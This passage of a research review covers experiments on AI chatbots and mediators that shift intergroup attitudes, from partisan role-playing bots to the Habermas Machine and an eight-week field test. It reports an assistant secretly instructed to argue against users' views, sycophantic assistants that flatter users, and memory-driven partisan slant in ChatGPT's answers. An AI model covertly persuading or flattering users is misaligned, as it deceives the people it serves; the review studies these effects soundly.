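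Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who argued for their own view became less polarized in their feelings than people who argued against it, by 0.21 SD. This is probably because participants defending their own view heard the opposing case from the bot, while those playing devil's advocate heard the bot argue for what they already believed. Playing devil's advocate worked better in a cooperative discussion than in a debate, by 0.26 SD.

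The bot did not outperform essay writing overall. It had a possible advantage of 0.33 SD among people who argued for their own view (p = 0.058) and almost none among the others. With only 58 essay writers divided between two tasks, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Among people who argued for their own view, the bot also reduced support for democratic norms by 0.35 SD relative to essay writing.

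### Prejudice outside party politics

Many hostile beliefs about minorities are factual claims, which a bot can dispute without pretending to belong to the group. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, with support from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. They recruited 1,224 adults who thought at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories was probably true, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Participants explained their belief and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had instructed to talk them out of it, mainly with facts.

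The debunking conversation reduced confidence in the theory by 13.1 points out of 100 compared with a control group that chatted about working from home. A third group had the same chat about work and then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a dangerous conspiracy theory. The message made the researchers' attitude obvious but gave no counterevidence. The debunking conversation reduced belief by 9.3 points more than the message did, so it is unlikely that participants were only saying what the researchers wanted to hear. But some people may have resented the message and held their belief more firmly, so the comparison doesn't completely rule this out.

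Disbelieving the theory did not generally make people like Jews more. Favourability toward Jews rose by 0.95 points relative to the control group, with an interval from −0.59 to 2.49. It rose by 7.3 points among the 266 participants, about a fifth of the sample, who had started below the midpoint of the scale. ADL's press release *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025) correctly reports this as a 25% improvement among people with unfavourable views.

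The two results are compatible. If a fifth of the participants gained 7.3 points and the rest did not change, the average would rise by about 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Many of the other participants already viewed Jews favourably, even though they believed some Jews were conspiring, so they had less dislike for the facts to reduce.

Researchers have also used chatbots to try to change whom people see as part of their group. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) builds on the theory that people treat others better once they see them as members of a larger shared group. In the study, 658 White, non-Latine American adults talked to GPT-4o about Latine immigrants for five rounds. Depending on the condition, the bot presented the immigrants as fellow Americans, as both Latine and American, or as a culturally separate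 group. A control group talked about technology.

The researchers included the dual identity because the theory has a known difficulty. Members of the majority may assume that a real American is someone like themselves, and then look down on immigrants who differ. A feeling of unity can also make discrimination seem like a less urgent problem.

Both inclusive framings made participants less likely to see the immigrants as a separate group. Participants in those conditions were also more willing to act on the immigrants' behalf, but the conversations had no significant direct effect on what they did or on their beliefs about diversity. Participants who saw less separation were more willing to help, but the researchers did not randomize how participants saw the immigrants, so this correlation cannot show that the change in perception made them more willing.

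### Why feelings change

Researchers have offered at least four explanations for why people feel warmer toward the other group after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot may persuade them on the issue, correct their beliefs about that group, treat them kindly or surprise them.

Persuasion is the easiest to rule out as a general explanation, because a bot can change people's feelings without persuading them, and persuasion often occurs without warmer feelings. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants' feelings changed although their positions did not. Walter's Ukraine experiment changed positions but not warmth toward opponents. Hruschka and Appel's blunt bot made opinions more moderate while apparently making people colder.

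Evidence is mixed on whether correcting people's beliefs about another group improves their attitudes toward it. In Lira Luttges and colleagues' study, Democrats who became more accurate about Republicans also tended to become warmer toward them. Republicans warmed toward Democrats by about 3.5 degrees, but this was unrelated to changes in their accuracy, so something else must have caused it. Rabb and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they randomized the correction itself. They found that it improved attitudes only among people who already disliked Jews.

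Lira Luttges and colleagues also had a language model score the bots' side of 4,012 conversations. They conclude that bots from the other party differed from the pet-debating bots more in information than in friendliness. The scoring rules made this almost inevitable, because they defined information partly as content that contradicts stereotypes of the group the bot represents, and gave the lowest score to any bot that represented no group. The pet-debating bots scored slightly higher on the other measure of information, how specific the bot was.

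The Republican bot in the three-arm experiment scored no higher than the pet bot on friendliness and slightly lower on empathy, but it still raised warmth toward Republicans. Kind treatment therefore doesn't fully explain the increase, though Hruschka and Appel's experiments suggest that unkind treatment can do damage.

The role of surprise is harder to assess because people may just like whichever group agrees with them. That could also explain why Kim and colleagues found that an agreeable Republican bot made Democrats warmer toward Republicans, while a disagreeable Democratic bot made them colder toward their own party. The survey had asked participants beforehand how much they expected each party to agree with them, so the data for a better test may already exist. If surprise matters, the agreeing bot from the other party should have the largest effect on people who expected that party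 to disagree. The effect should be about the same for everyone if agreement alone is enough.

Separating the other explanations would take an experiment that varies three things independently:

- whether the bot gives accurate survey results about the other party or talks about something else
- whether it is friendly or curt
- whether it speaks as a supporter of that party or as an ordinary assistant.

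If warmth rises because beliefs are corrected, the survey results should raise it whoever delivers them and in whatever tone. If kindness is the cause, friendly bots should raise warmth even without the survey results. Researchers would also measure participants' own positions to check whether the bots had persuaded them. Because every participant counts in all three comparisons, about 1,400 people across the eight groups would be enough to detect a 3-degree effect of any one of the three features, assuming an SD of 20 degrees.

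### Whether a simulation counts as contact

Lira Luttges and colleagues argue that talking to a bot can serve the purpose of intergroup contact, and in some ways serve it better, even though it is not contact in Pettigrew and Tropp's sense. People avoid political opponents because they expect an unpleasant conversation. A bot cannot take offense or think less of people, so they can concentrate on what it says. Hruschka and Appel add that people apply social habits to machines that use language, and that a good conversation with one can affect how they judge other people.

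To support their case, Lira Luttges and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Santoro and Broockman. In that experiment, supporters of different parties became less hostile after describing their perfect day to each other, but not after discussing their political disagreements. Talking to the bots raised warmth even though the topic was politics. But participants who talked to bots were told to find out how the other side thinks, which is closer to an interview than to an argument. People might also get on well with a human opponent if researchers asked them only to listen and learn. In the aversion study, some participants discussed immigration with real opponents, and the researchers found no insults or profanity in any of the conversations.

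The bot also seems to work differently from a person. Lira Luttges and colleagues note that contact between people reduces prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, but they attribute the bot's effect mainly to information. If they are right, talking to the bot is more like reading a good article about Republicans than meeting a Republican. Walter found that a plain list of arguments worked as well as a chat, which fits this explanation, although that result concerned opinions, not feelings.

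People also may not generalize from the bot to the group. Someone who meets a pleasant Republican can decide that this one is an exception, and someone talking to a bot can also decide that it isn't a Republican at all. Kim and colleagues found that participants considered the surprising bots less representative of their parties. Those bots still had the largest combined effect, so these doubts do not cancel it, at least in the first few minutes.

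Expecting to talk to a human may itself affect attitudes toward opponents. Walter had to tell participants in advance if they were going to talk to a human. Before the conversation began, those participants differed from the others in their feelings toward opponents, their willingness to compromise and how morally similar they thought opponents were.

Trust is the strongest reason not to count talking to a bot as contact with the other group. A bot that plays a Republican has nothing to gain from cheating a Democrat, so the Democrat cannot learn from it whether Republicans keep their word. People can learn this from contact with real people, as when teammates rely on one another for a whole season. Talking to a bot could still make people more willing to try real contact, and the only direct evidence here that it does is that the share who chose a real conversation rose from 61% to 67%. To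 find out whether it also builds trust, researchers could assign people to talk to a bot or to a real member of the other party, and then have everyone play a trust game with a stranger from that party.

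## AI mediators in conversations between people

Unlike a chatbot that plays a Republican, an AI mediator works between real people. Researchers have mainly tested three kinds:

- A rewriter suggests other ways to phrase a message before its author sends it.
- A facilitator posts questions in a group discussion.
- A drafter gathers everyone's opinions and writes statements that the whole group might accept.

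These tools differ in how much direct contact people have. With a facilitator, people write their own messages and read each other's. With a rewriter, a model may have worded the messages they read. With a drafter, they may never address each other directly.

### Politer messages about guns

In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues ran an early test of an AI rewriter (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023). They paired 1,574 Americans for online chats about gun regulation. Everyone who wanted stricter gun laws talked to someone who thought the laws were about right or too strict.

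In about two-thirds of the pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The assistant intercepted that person's first message of more than four words, and then a message on every other turn. It offered three new versions: one that restated the partner's point, one that acknowledged the partner's view without agreeing with it, and one that was simply more polite. The user could send or edit any of these, or keep the original. Users accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time. (The paper counts 1,798 accepted suggestions but only 899 replaced messages, exactly half as many, so it may have counted each suggestion twice. The acceptance rate would be the same either way.)

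The partners, who had no assistant themselves, benefited most clearly. In chats long enough for the assistant to make at least one suggestion, they rated the quality of the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did, on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", the willingness to grant political opponents the same right to argue their case that one wants for oneself. The reciprocity questions were about opponents on gun policy in general, not just the partner. People who used the assistant didn't rate their conversations higher, but their democratic reciprocity rose about as much as their partners' did. The assistant did not change participants' views on gun policy.

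In chats that reached the planned four suggestions, the partners' gain in democratic reciprocity was about 6 points, which Argyle and colleagues take as a sign that more exposure has larger effects. But the trend across chat lengths is hard to interpret. Only 44% of participants were in chats that reached four suggestions, and people who stay to the end of an argument about guns may respond unusually well to courtesy. The comparison between assisted and unassisted chats at each length is probably fair, because nearly the same share of each reached the full length.

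Argyle and colleagues call their study a field experiment, but a survey firm recruited the participants, who chatted on a purpose-built site and answered a questionnaire straight afterwards. Democratic reciprocity is closer to tolerance than to trust, since someone can defend an opponent's right to speak and still expect that opponent to cheat. The improvement also depended partly on wording that came from the other person's AI assistant, so a gun owner who comes away thinking that supporters of gun control are good listeners may be disappointed when talking to one without an assistant.

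### Suggestions and the choice of company

Argyle and colleagues assigned conversation partners, but people online usually choose their own and can leave a conversation that annoys them. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, tested whether AI suggestions affect that choice. In each session, 6 to 15 Americans discussed a divisive topic in chat rooms of three or four. After each of four three-minute rounds, participants could stay, move to another room or open a new one.

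The researchers randomly assigned 60 sessions to three conditions. In one, participants had no help. In another, GPT-4o suggested messages that argued for the user's opinion, even if it was divisive. In the third, GPT-4o also had information about the other participants' views, and it suggested messages that acknowledged their points and sought common ground.

To measure how far people sorted themselves by opinion, Huq and colleagues correlated the opinions of people who shared a room. A correlation of 1 would mean that people shared rooms only with those who agreed with them, and 0 would mean that opinions were mixed at random. With the cooperative suggestions, the correlation fell by an average of 0.135 over the session. Without help, it stayed level or rose slightly. The one-sided suggestions made no significant difference to the correlation, but they made the average opinions of different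 rooms drift apart faster.

People switched rooms about equally often in all three conditions, and only 6.4% of participants ever changed their opinion, so the difference between conditions came from which rooms people moved to. Rooms with many positive messages tended to become more mixed in the next round. The cooperative suggestions made messages more positive, even though a quarter of participants never used one. The people who used the suggestions most also wrote the most, so the suggestions made up a large share of the conversation.

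Staying in a room for three more minutes takes very little effort, but it is at least behaviour, and reflects willingness to deal with the other side more closely than most measures in this field do. The statistical evidence may be weaker than it looks, because the main analysis appears to treat successive rounds of the same session as separate observations.

It is also uncertain whether people need AI for this. Huq and colleagues later ran 20 more sessions in which participants saw on-screen instructions to acknowledge others' points and find common ground, and these instructions had no detectable effect on sorting. But those sessions took place in May 2026, nine months or more after the others, so participants were not randomly assigned to get instructions or suggestions. The result for one-sided suggestions may matter more in practice, since many writing tools help users make their own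 case without any information about the reader's opinions.

### A facilitator in Afghanistan

The experiment by Sahab and colleagues is the main test of a facilitator between ethnic groups in conflict. It took place in May and June 2022, less than a year after the Taliban returned to power. From 1,226 eligible volunteers, the researchers drew 64 Pashtuns, 32 Tajiks and 32 Hazaras and put them in single-sex groups of four. Participants were anonymous, but their screen names showed their ethnicity, as in "Mr. A Hazara".

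Each group first spent two hours in a live text discussion, drafting a proposal for Afghanistan's frozen assets. Over the next three days, members wrote a plan for upgrading informal settlements, posting whenever they liked. They answered questions about prejudice and anxiety before the first discussion, between the two discussions, and after the second.

The chatbot, whose profile name was "AI facilitator", was much simpler than today's assistants. A classifier labelled each post as an issue, an idea, or an argument for or against an idea, and preset rules determined what the bot asked. The bot posted about once for every three comments from participants. Sahab and colleagues tried three versions that responded to different kinds of post, and detected no difference between them.

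People in the groups with a bot wrote an average of 1,909 words in the three-day discussion, compared with 1,504 in the control groups. On the social distance scale, average prejudice fell from 3.04 to 2.78 with the bot and rose from 2.50 to 3.00 without it. Trends in both prejudice (p = 0.012) and anxiety (p = 0.040) differed significantly between the bot and control groups. Sahab and colleagues concluded that the bot improved relations between the ethnic groups.

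The two arms started at different levels, so part of this difference may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move back toward the average. The starting average for all 128 people was about 2.9. Even with no bot, the control groups would probably have risen toward 2.9 and the other groups fallen slightly, and both arms did move in those directions.

The published results make it possible to estimate roughly how much of the effect this explains. They imply that if two people in the same arm differed by one point at the start, they differed by about 0.62 points at the end. The adjusted effect is therefore:

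*Adjusted effect = difference at the end − 0.62 × difference at the start*

The groups with a bot started 0.54 points higher on prejudice than the control groups and finished 0.22 points lower. The adjusted effect is therefore −0.22 − 0.62 × 0.54, or about −0.55 points. Comparing the two changes gives −0.76, so regression to the mean explains about a quarter of the apparent effect. The result for anxiety is weaker. The groups with a bot started 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale and finished 0.03 points lower, so most of their drop relative to the control groups closed the initial gap.

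An effect of 0.55 points is about 0.37 SD, more than four times the average in Lowe's review of contact experiments. The 128 people were not independent, but treating them as if they were gives a margin of error of about 0.46 points.

### Why 128 people count as fewer

People who spend three days in the same discussion affect one another. Only 8 of the 32 groups had no bot, so a single bad conversation could shift the control arm's average. If a quarrel in one control group raised all four members' prejudice by two points, the average for the 32 people in the control arm would rise by 0.25 points, half of the increase that Sahab and colleagues observed.

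The design effect measures how much information a study loses in this way:

*Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people per group and *ρ* (rho) is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. If *ρ* is 0, people in the same group are no more alike than people in different groups. If it is 1, everyone in a group gives the same answer, so a group of four provides no more information than one person. With groups of four and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, and the 128 participants provide as much information as about 98 independent people (128 ÷ 1.3).

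The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect. The table applies this to the adjusted effect of 0.55 points.

| ρ | Design effect | Independent people that 128 are worth | Independent people that the 32 controls are worth | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 128 | 32 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 98 | 25 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 80 | 20 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 67 | 17 | 0.63 |

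The effect is statistically significant if *ρ* is 0.1, but not if it is 0.2. Sahab and colleagues analysed participants as independent individuals and did not report *ρ*. They did not preregister their analysis, because they were unsure whether they could do the research under the Taliban.

The bot may well have helped, but the experiment can't show that its questions were the reason, because there was no comparison group with a human facilitator or with a bot that posted something other than questions. Participants may have been more careful because they could see something connected with the researchers in the discussion. Sahab and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the bot as an authority figure, which would fit Allport's condition that authorities support the contact.

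### An agent that speaks for absent people

A facilitator is of little use to groups that do not share a language, so *GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that conveys one group's views to another. Three Chinese students at Japanese universities discussed, in Chinese, how Japanese and Chinese students could live together in a dormitory. The researchers gave the transcript, the students' plans and their self-introductions to a Gemini model, which represented the students in Japanese.

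Seventeen Japanese students in six groups worked on the same problem. Three groups consulted the agent for half an hour, and the other three spent that time reading a translated document with the same material. The Chinese students took no part in these sessions, so the agent resembles the chatbots that play a typical Republican, except that real people had supplied its opinions. Two of the three Chinese students later checked its 30 replies. One judged that 29 replies matched what the group had said or the student's own beliefs, and the other judged that 28 did. The errors included mixing up two students' biographies and bringing up a cultural conflict that nobody had discussed.

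The paper's abstract says that the agent reduced anxiety and improved perspective-taking more than the document did. But the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant on any of the eight measures, as the paper itself reports further on. The starting levels were also unequal, as they were in Afghanistan:

| Measure (1–7) | Agent, before → after | Document, before → after |
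|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about meeting Chinese students | 5.30 → 4.13 | 4.40 → 4.06 |
| Understanding of their point of view | 2.54 → 4.06 | 3.81 → 4.63 |

Students who had used the agent improved more than the readers but ended up slightly more anxious and less confident that they understood the Chinese students. With three groups in each condition, the experiment could not distinguish a benefit of the agent from chance differences in who was in each group. Students in both conditions improved on most measures, but all of them received the material, so some of that improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice or from wanting to please the researchers.

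The interviews are more informative. Several students said they had left it to the agent to think about the Chinese students' point of view. One said that, for this reason, "[I] did not actively put myself in their position." Readers of the document more often described the Chinese students as distinct individuals, and some said they now wanted to meet them. Students who had used the agent were more likely to say that they would no longer avoid such a meeting but felt no new wish to seek one out. If larger studies find the same pattern, an agent might be better at calming people before a meeting than at persuading them to arrange one.

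### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a drafter on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

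1. Each participant privately wrote an opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. One language model wrote many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicted, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and kept the best candidates.
5. Participants ranked these themselves, and the winner went back to everyone for written criticism.
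6. The system wrote revised statements that took the criticism into account, and participants ranked those too.

Participants preferred the final revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. To test whether they liked it better only because they had worked on it, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticism, but some of the new statements came from a version of the system that had not seen the criticism. Participants ranked the statements that used their criticism higher.

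To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to write statements. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not detectably fairer as summaries or better at including the minority's view.

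The AI mediator writes somewhat better statements than a trained amateur. Professional mediators do much more, such as asking people what they need and noticing when someone is about to walk out, and the experiment tested none of these skills. The human mediators in the experiment also could not revise their statements after hearing criticism.

Participants' own opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement on an issue by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. Scores rose after discussions through the machine, but not when participants only read one another's opinions.

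How the AI mediator treats minorities depends partly on how it counts votes. It uses the Schulze method, a ranked-choice rule under which a statement that three of five people rank first wins even if the other two rank it last. However, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave the minority extra weight.

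### Why agreement is not trust

People can endorse the same statement without trusting each other, because endorsing it puts no one at risk if the other side breaks its word. Two neighbours can both sign a statement about the voting age, for example, and still refuse to lend each other money. Tessler and colleagues did not set out to measure trust, and their groups were made up of British adults who happened to be in the same online session, not rivals such as Protestants and Catholics in Northern Ireland.

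The design may even remove some of what builds trust, because each participant communicated only with the machine and never saw an opponent make a concession. If the final statement includes one, participants may credit the software instead of the other side. Hata and colleagues similarly object that such systems leave out the direct encounter with other people's views that produces empathy. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post from the computing magazine CACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation.

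The results from the gun chats support treating agreement and trust separately. People in those chats became more respectful of their opponents but didn't agree with them any more than before. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people came to agree more, but the researchers didn't ask how they felt about one another. Agreement could still lead to trust later, because it gives each side a promise to keep. To test this, researchers would have to follow people after they had agreed to do something for each other.

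### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

An AI drafter has also been used in a real peace effort. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process run with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations, from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate online dialogues. About 120 people from all three groups then took part in a joint dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

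Participants wrote anonymous answers and voted on a sample of one another's. An algorithm estimated the missing votes and picked out answers with support on every side, partly by giving each answer this score:

*Score = lowest share of agreement in any of the three groups*

An answer with 98% support in two groups and 60% in the third scores 60, so it ranks below one with 85% support in all three. This scoring method protects small groups better than the Habermas Machine's election, in which a majority can outvote everyone else. GPT-4 then condensed the chosen answers into short statements, Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked them, and all participants voted on the final wording.

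The joint dialogue produced five demands for world leaders, each with at least 90% support in every group. Participants ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. Five messages to people in the region each had at least 84% support, and the least popular called for an end to occupation and settlement expansion. The Alliance could use the demands in its work with governments, and no experiment with mediators has led to as much.

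Some of the most useful work happened in discussion between people, without the software. Israeli Jews had said that nobody should justify the attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian organisers discussed this, some worried that it would rule out any talk of causes. They agreed that people could explain why the attack happened but not claim that it was morally right.

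Konya and colleagues present this as a case study and acknowledge that it had no controlled comparison. The participants were volunteers who already worked for peace, so many might have signed a call for a ceasefire and the release of hostages in April, before any dialogue. The method also favours bland statements, since people on opposite sides agree more easily on "recognize both sides' trauma" than on where to draw a border.

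Unlike the experiments, the process involved real adversaries with a great deal at stake, but it had no control group, so it can't show what the AI contributed. Konya and colleagues believe that the separate dialogues restored some trust, though they report no measure of it. A future process could randomise whether organisations are invited to join early or late, then record how many from each side start working together before the late group joins.

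## Experiments with assistants in everyday use

People mostly use AI assistants for their own purposes, such as rewriting an email or planning a trip. An assistant can affect how they see another group only if something connected with that group, such as politics, comes up. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of 250,000 conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. These shares rise near an election. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

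Claude's users may not be typical, since polls by the research group Epoch AI suggest that only about 4% of US adults use it in a given week. But if people discuss politics just as rarely with other assistants, experiments that pay everyone to discuss a political topic will overstate what assistants do in ordinary life. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that AI's persuasiveness may be hard to turn into real-world influence. To test that, researchers have to let people talk with assistants about whatever they like.

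### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own assistant for their experiment. It offered web search, voice conversations and a phone app, and ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another assistant could bring a summary of their preferences. Participants then spent about four weeks getting used to the new assistant and were paid for tasks such as planning a trip.

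After that, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three arms for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation.
- 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people also kept the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive chat about basic income inside the final survey.

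The hidden instruction told the assistant to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes or automation and add one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. A supporter of basic income who asked about retirement savings might read a passing remark about its cost. The researchers randomly assigned a direction to people with no view. All participants had agreed beforehand that they might encounter persuasive material.

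Velez and colleagues chose basic income as a topic on which persuasion had a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it is easier to work into everyday conversation than abortion or immigration. Participants also received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

After eight weeks, 81% of participants in each arm answered the final survey. The hidden arguments had moved views on basic income toward the side the assistant argued by 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or about half a point. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a hypothetical vote. The hidden arguments would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21 percentage points.

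The evidence that the hidden arguments had any effect is weak. The 95% interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD, and the result is significant because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. None of the weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect.

### Why the effect was so small

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the treatment group to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on its home page, in all three arms. By the end, 60% of the treatment group had encountered the topic at least once. Even with these changes, the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

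Dividing the assignment effect by that share gives a rough effect among the exposed:

*0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.06 SD*

This calculation assumes that the assistant never mentioned basic income to anyone in the other arms, although an ordinary assistant might well mention it to someone who asks about automation. If it did, the divisor should be smaller and the effect larger. The calculation also assumes that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through mentions of basic income. An assistant told to act as "a proponent" of the policy might also answer questions about taxes or welfare differently without mentioning it.

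Under a stricter definition, Velez and colleagues counted people as exposed only if the assistant had argued its assigned side at least once. It sometimes mentioned basic income without doing so. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment raised the share exposed by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD (95% interval 0.000 to 0.136). This estimate assumes that the non-committal mentions had no effect.

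Both figures are less than a fifth of the 0.36 SD from the open conversation. The assistant's failure to reach people therefore explains only about a factor of two in the tenfold gap between the treatments. The remaining factor of five comes from how little the arguments changed the people they did reach.

One likely reason is that those people read very little about basic income. The assistant argued its side in an average of about 2.7 conversations per person, and a typical conversation contained 54 words on the subject. They therefore read roughly 150 words in eight weeks, compared with 212 in the single open chat. Many had also read them weeks before the survey, whereas the researchers measured the open chat's effect immediately. The assignment effect was 0.099 SD among the quarter of respondents whose conversations in the previous 24 hours had given the assistant an opening to argue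 its side, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

Velez and colleagues also report that people who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded. They sorted participants by how many openings their conversations had offered before the treatment began. The top third then averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect did not differ detectably between them. This is weak evidence that extra exposure has no effect, because the expected difference was too small to detect. If every conversation had the same effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and the margin of error allows for a difference of about 0.08 SD.

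The models could change people's opinions. In a separate survey experiment, one conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. The researchers also paid participants to discuss social media with the new assistant during their first four weeks of using it. Assistants secretly instructed to defend social media moved opinions by 0.17 SD compared with assistants that gave a balanced account.

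Although these remarks were brief, people in the treatment group were 0.13 SD more likely than the control group to say the assistant was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using or recommend it. Bots that challenged people's expectations in one-off chats were also less popular, so a company may lose users whether it pushes a policy or tries to make users more tolerant.

### From a policy view to trust between groups

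The experiment measured support for a policy, not trust between groups, but its finding that the topic rarely came up probably applies to trust as well. Only 0.3% of conversations on the platform concerned immigration and 0.04% abortion, compared with 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work. About 0.7% concerned the midterm elections, although the treatment ended only weeks before the vote. An assistant designed to improve how Democrats see Republicans would therefore have fewer natural opportunities to raise its subject than one promoting basic income. The 12-degree difference that Lira Luttges and colleagues found after a ten-minute chat with a Republican bot does not imply that every user of an assistant would warm by that much.

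Questions about other ethnic or religious groups might come up in everyday requests, such as for help answering a message from a neighbour of another faith or advice on what to bring to a colleague's wedding. A count of political conversations would miss these requests, which may offer better opportunities to build trust than arguments about policy.

The size of the effect is less likely to generalize to attitudes toward the parties. These are more settled than opinions about basic income, so they may change even less. But the assistant only argued about a policy and did not describe the people on either side. Kim and colleagues' bots changed how people felt about the parties without changing the positions people held, so a small effect on opinions doesn't imply a small effect on feelings.

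Commercial assistants may also tend to agree with users rather than argue with them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that flatter users and affirm their views in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. After three weeks, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from such an assistant as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. This is the closest long-term evidence on how assistants affect relations between people, but it concerns existing relationships rather than relations between rival groups. If people come to expect constant agreement, they may find talking to a political opponent even less appealing, though nobody has tested this.

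### ChatGPT's answers before an election

An assistant may treat Democrats and Republicans differently because it remembers earlier conversations, even without a hidden instruction to do so. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton audit of 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts, conducted in five states with competitive Senate races in the last days before the 2026 midterms.

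Participants installed a browser extension that sent questions chosen by political scientists through their accounts. Some questions asked where the candidates stood on an issue, and others asked directly for voting advice. The extension sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so repeating the questions helped the researchers measure how much answers varied by chance. Two AI models then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of whether the answer had drawn on memory.

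With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD on average toward the user's own party, which is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

Memory can move an answer toward the user's party without making the answer favour that party. For one Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices, the answer was rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on, so memory made it more balanced. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the rating went from 0 with memory off to −3 with it on.

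The audit was an experiment on ChatGPT rather than its users, so it measured the answers people received but not how those answers affected them. Supporters of the two parties might trust each other less if each side gets a slightly more flattering account of its own candidates, but the audit didn't test this. It also didn't measure how often people ask such questions unprompted. In surveys cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project, between 8% and 40% of US adults said they had used AI for election information, depending on the wording of the question.

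The comparison may also understate how much ChatGPT adapts to its users, because ChatGPT can often see a person's name and approximate location even with memory off. The comparison can't show which memories cause the slant, either. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) addresses this by giving an AI agent a single line of memory about its user. The line may state the user's party or a job associated with one party, or mention that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. If stating the party changes the answers and mentioning the houseplant does not, the political content of the memory must be responsible.

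The Princeton results are preliminary. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that an MIT team studying the same question thought it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about systematic bias.

### Chatbots compared with internet search

The effect of assistants on society depends partly on what they replace. Someone who asks an assistant about immigration would otherwise probably have looked it up elsewhere. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with internet search, the most obvious alternative, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*.

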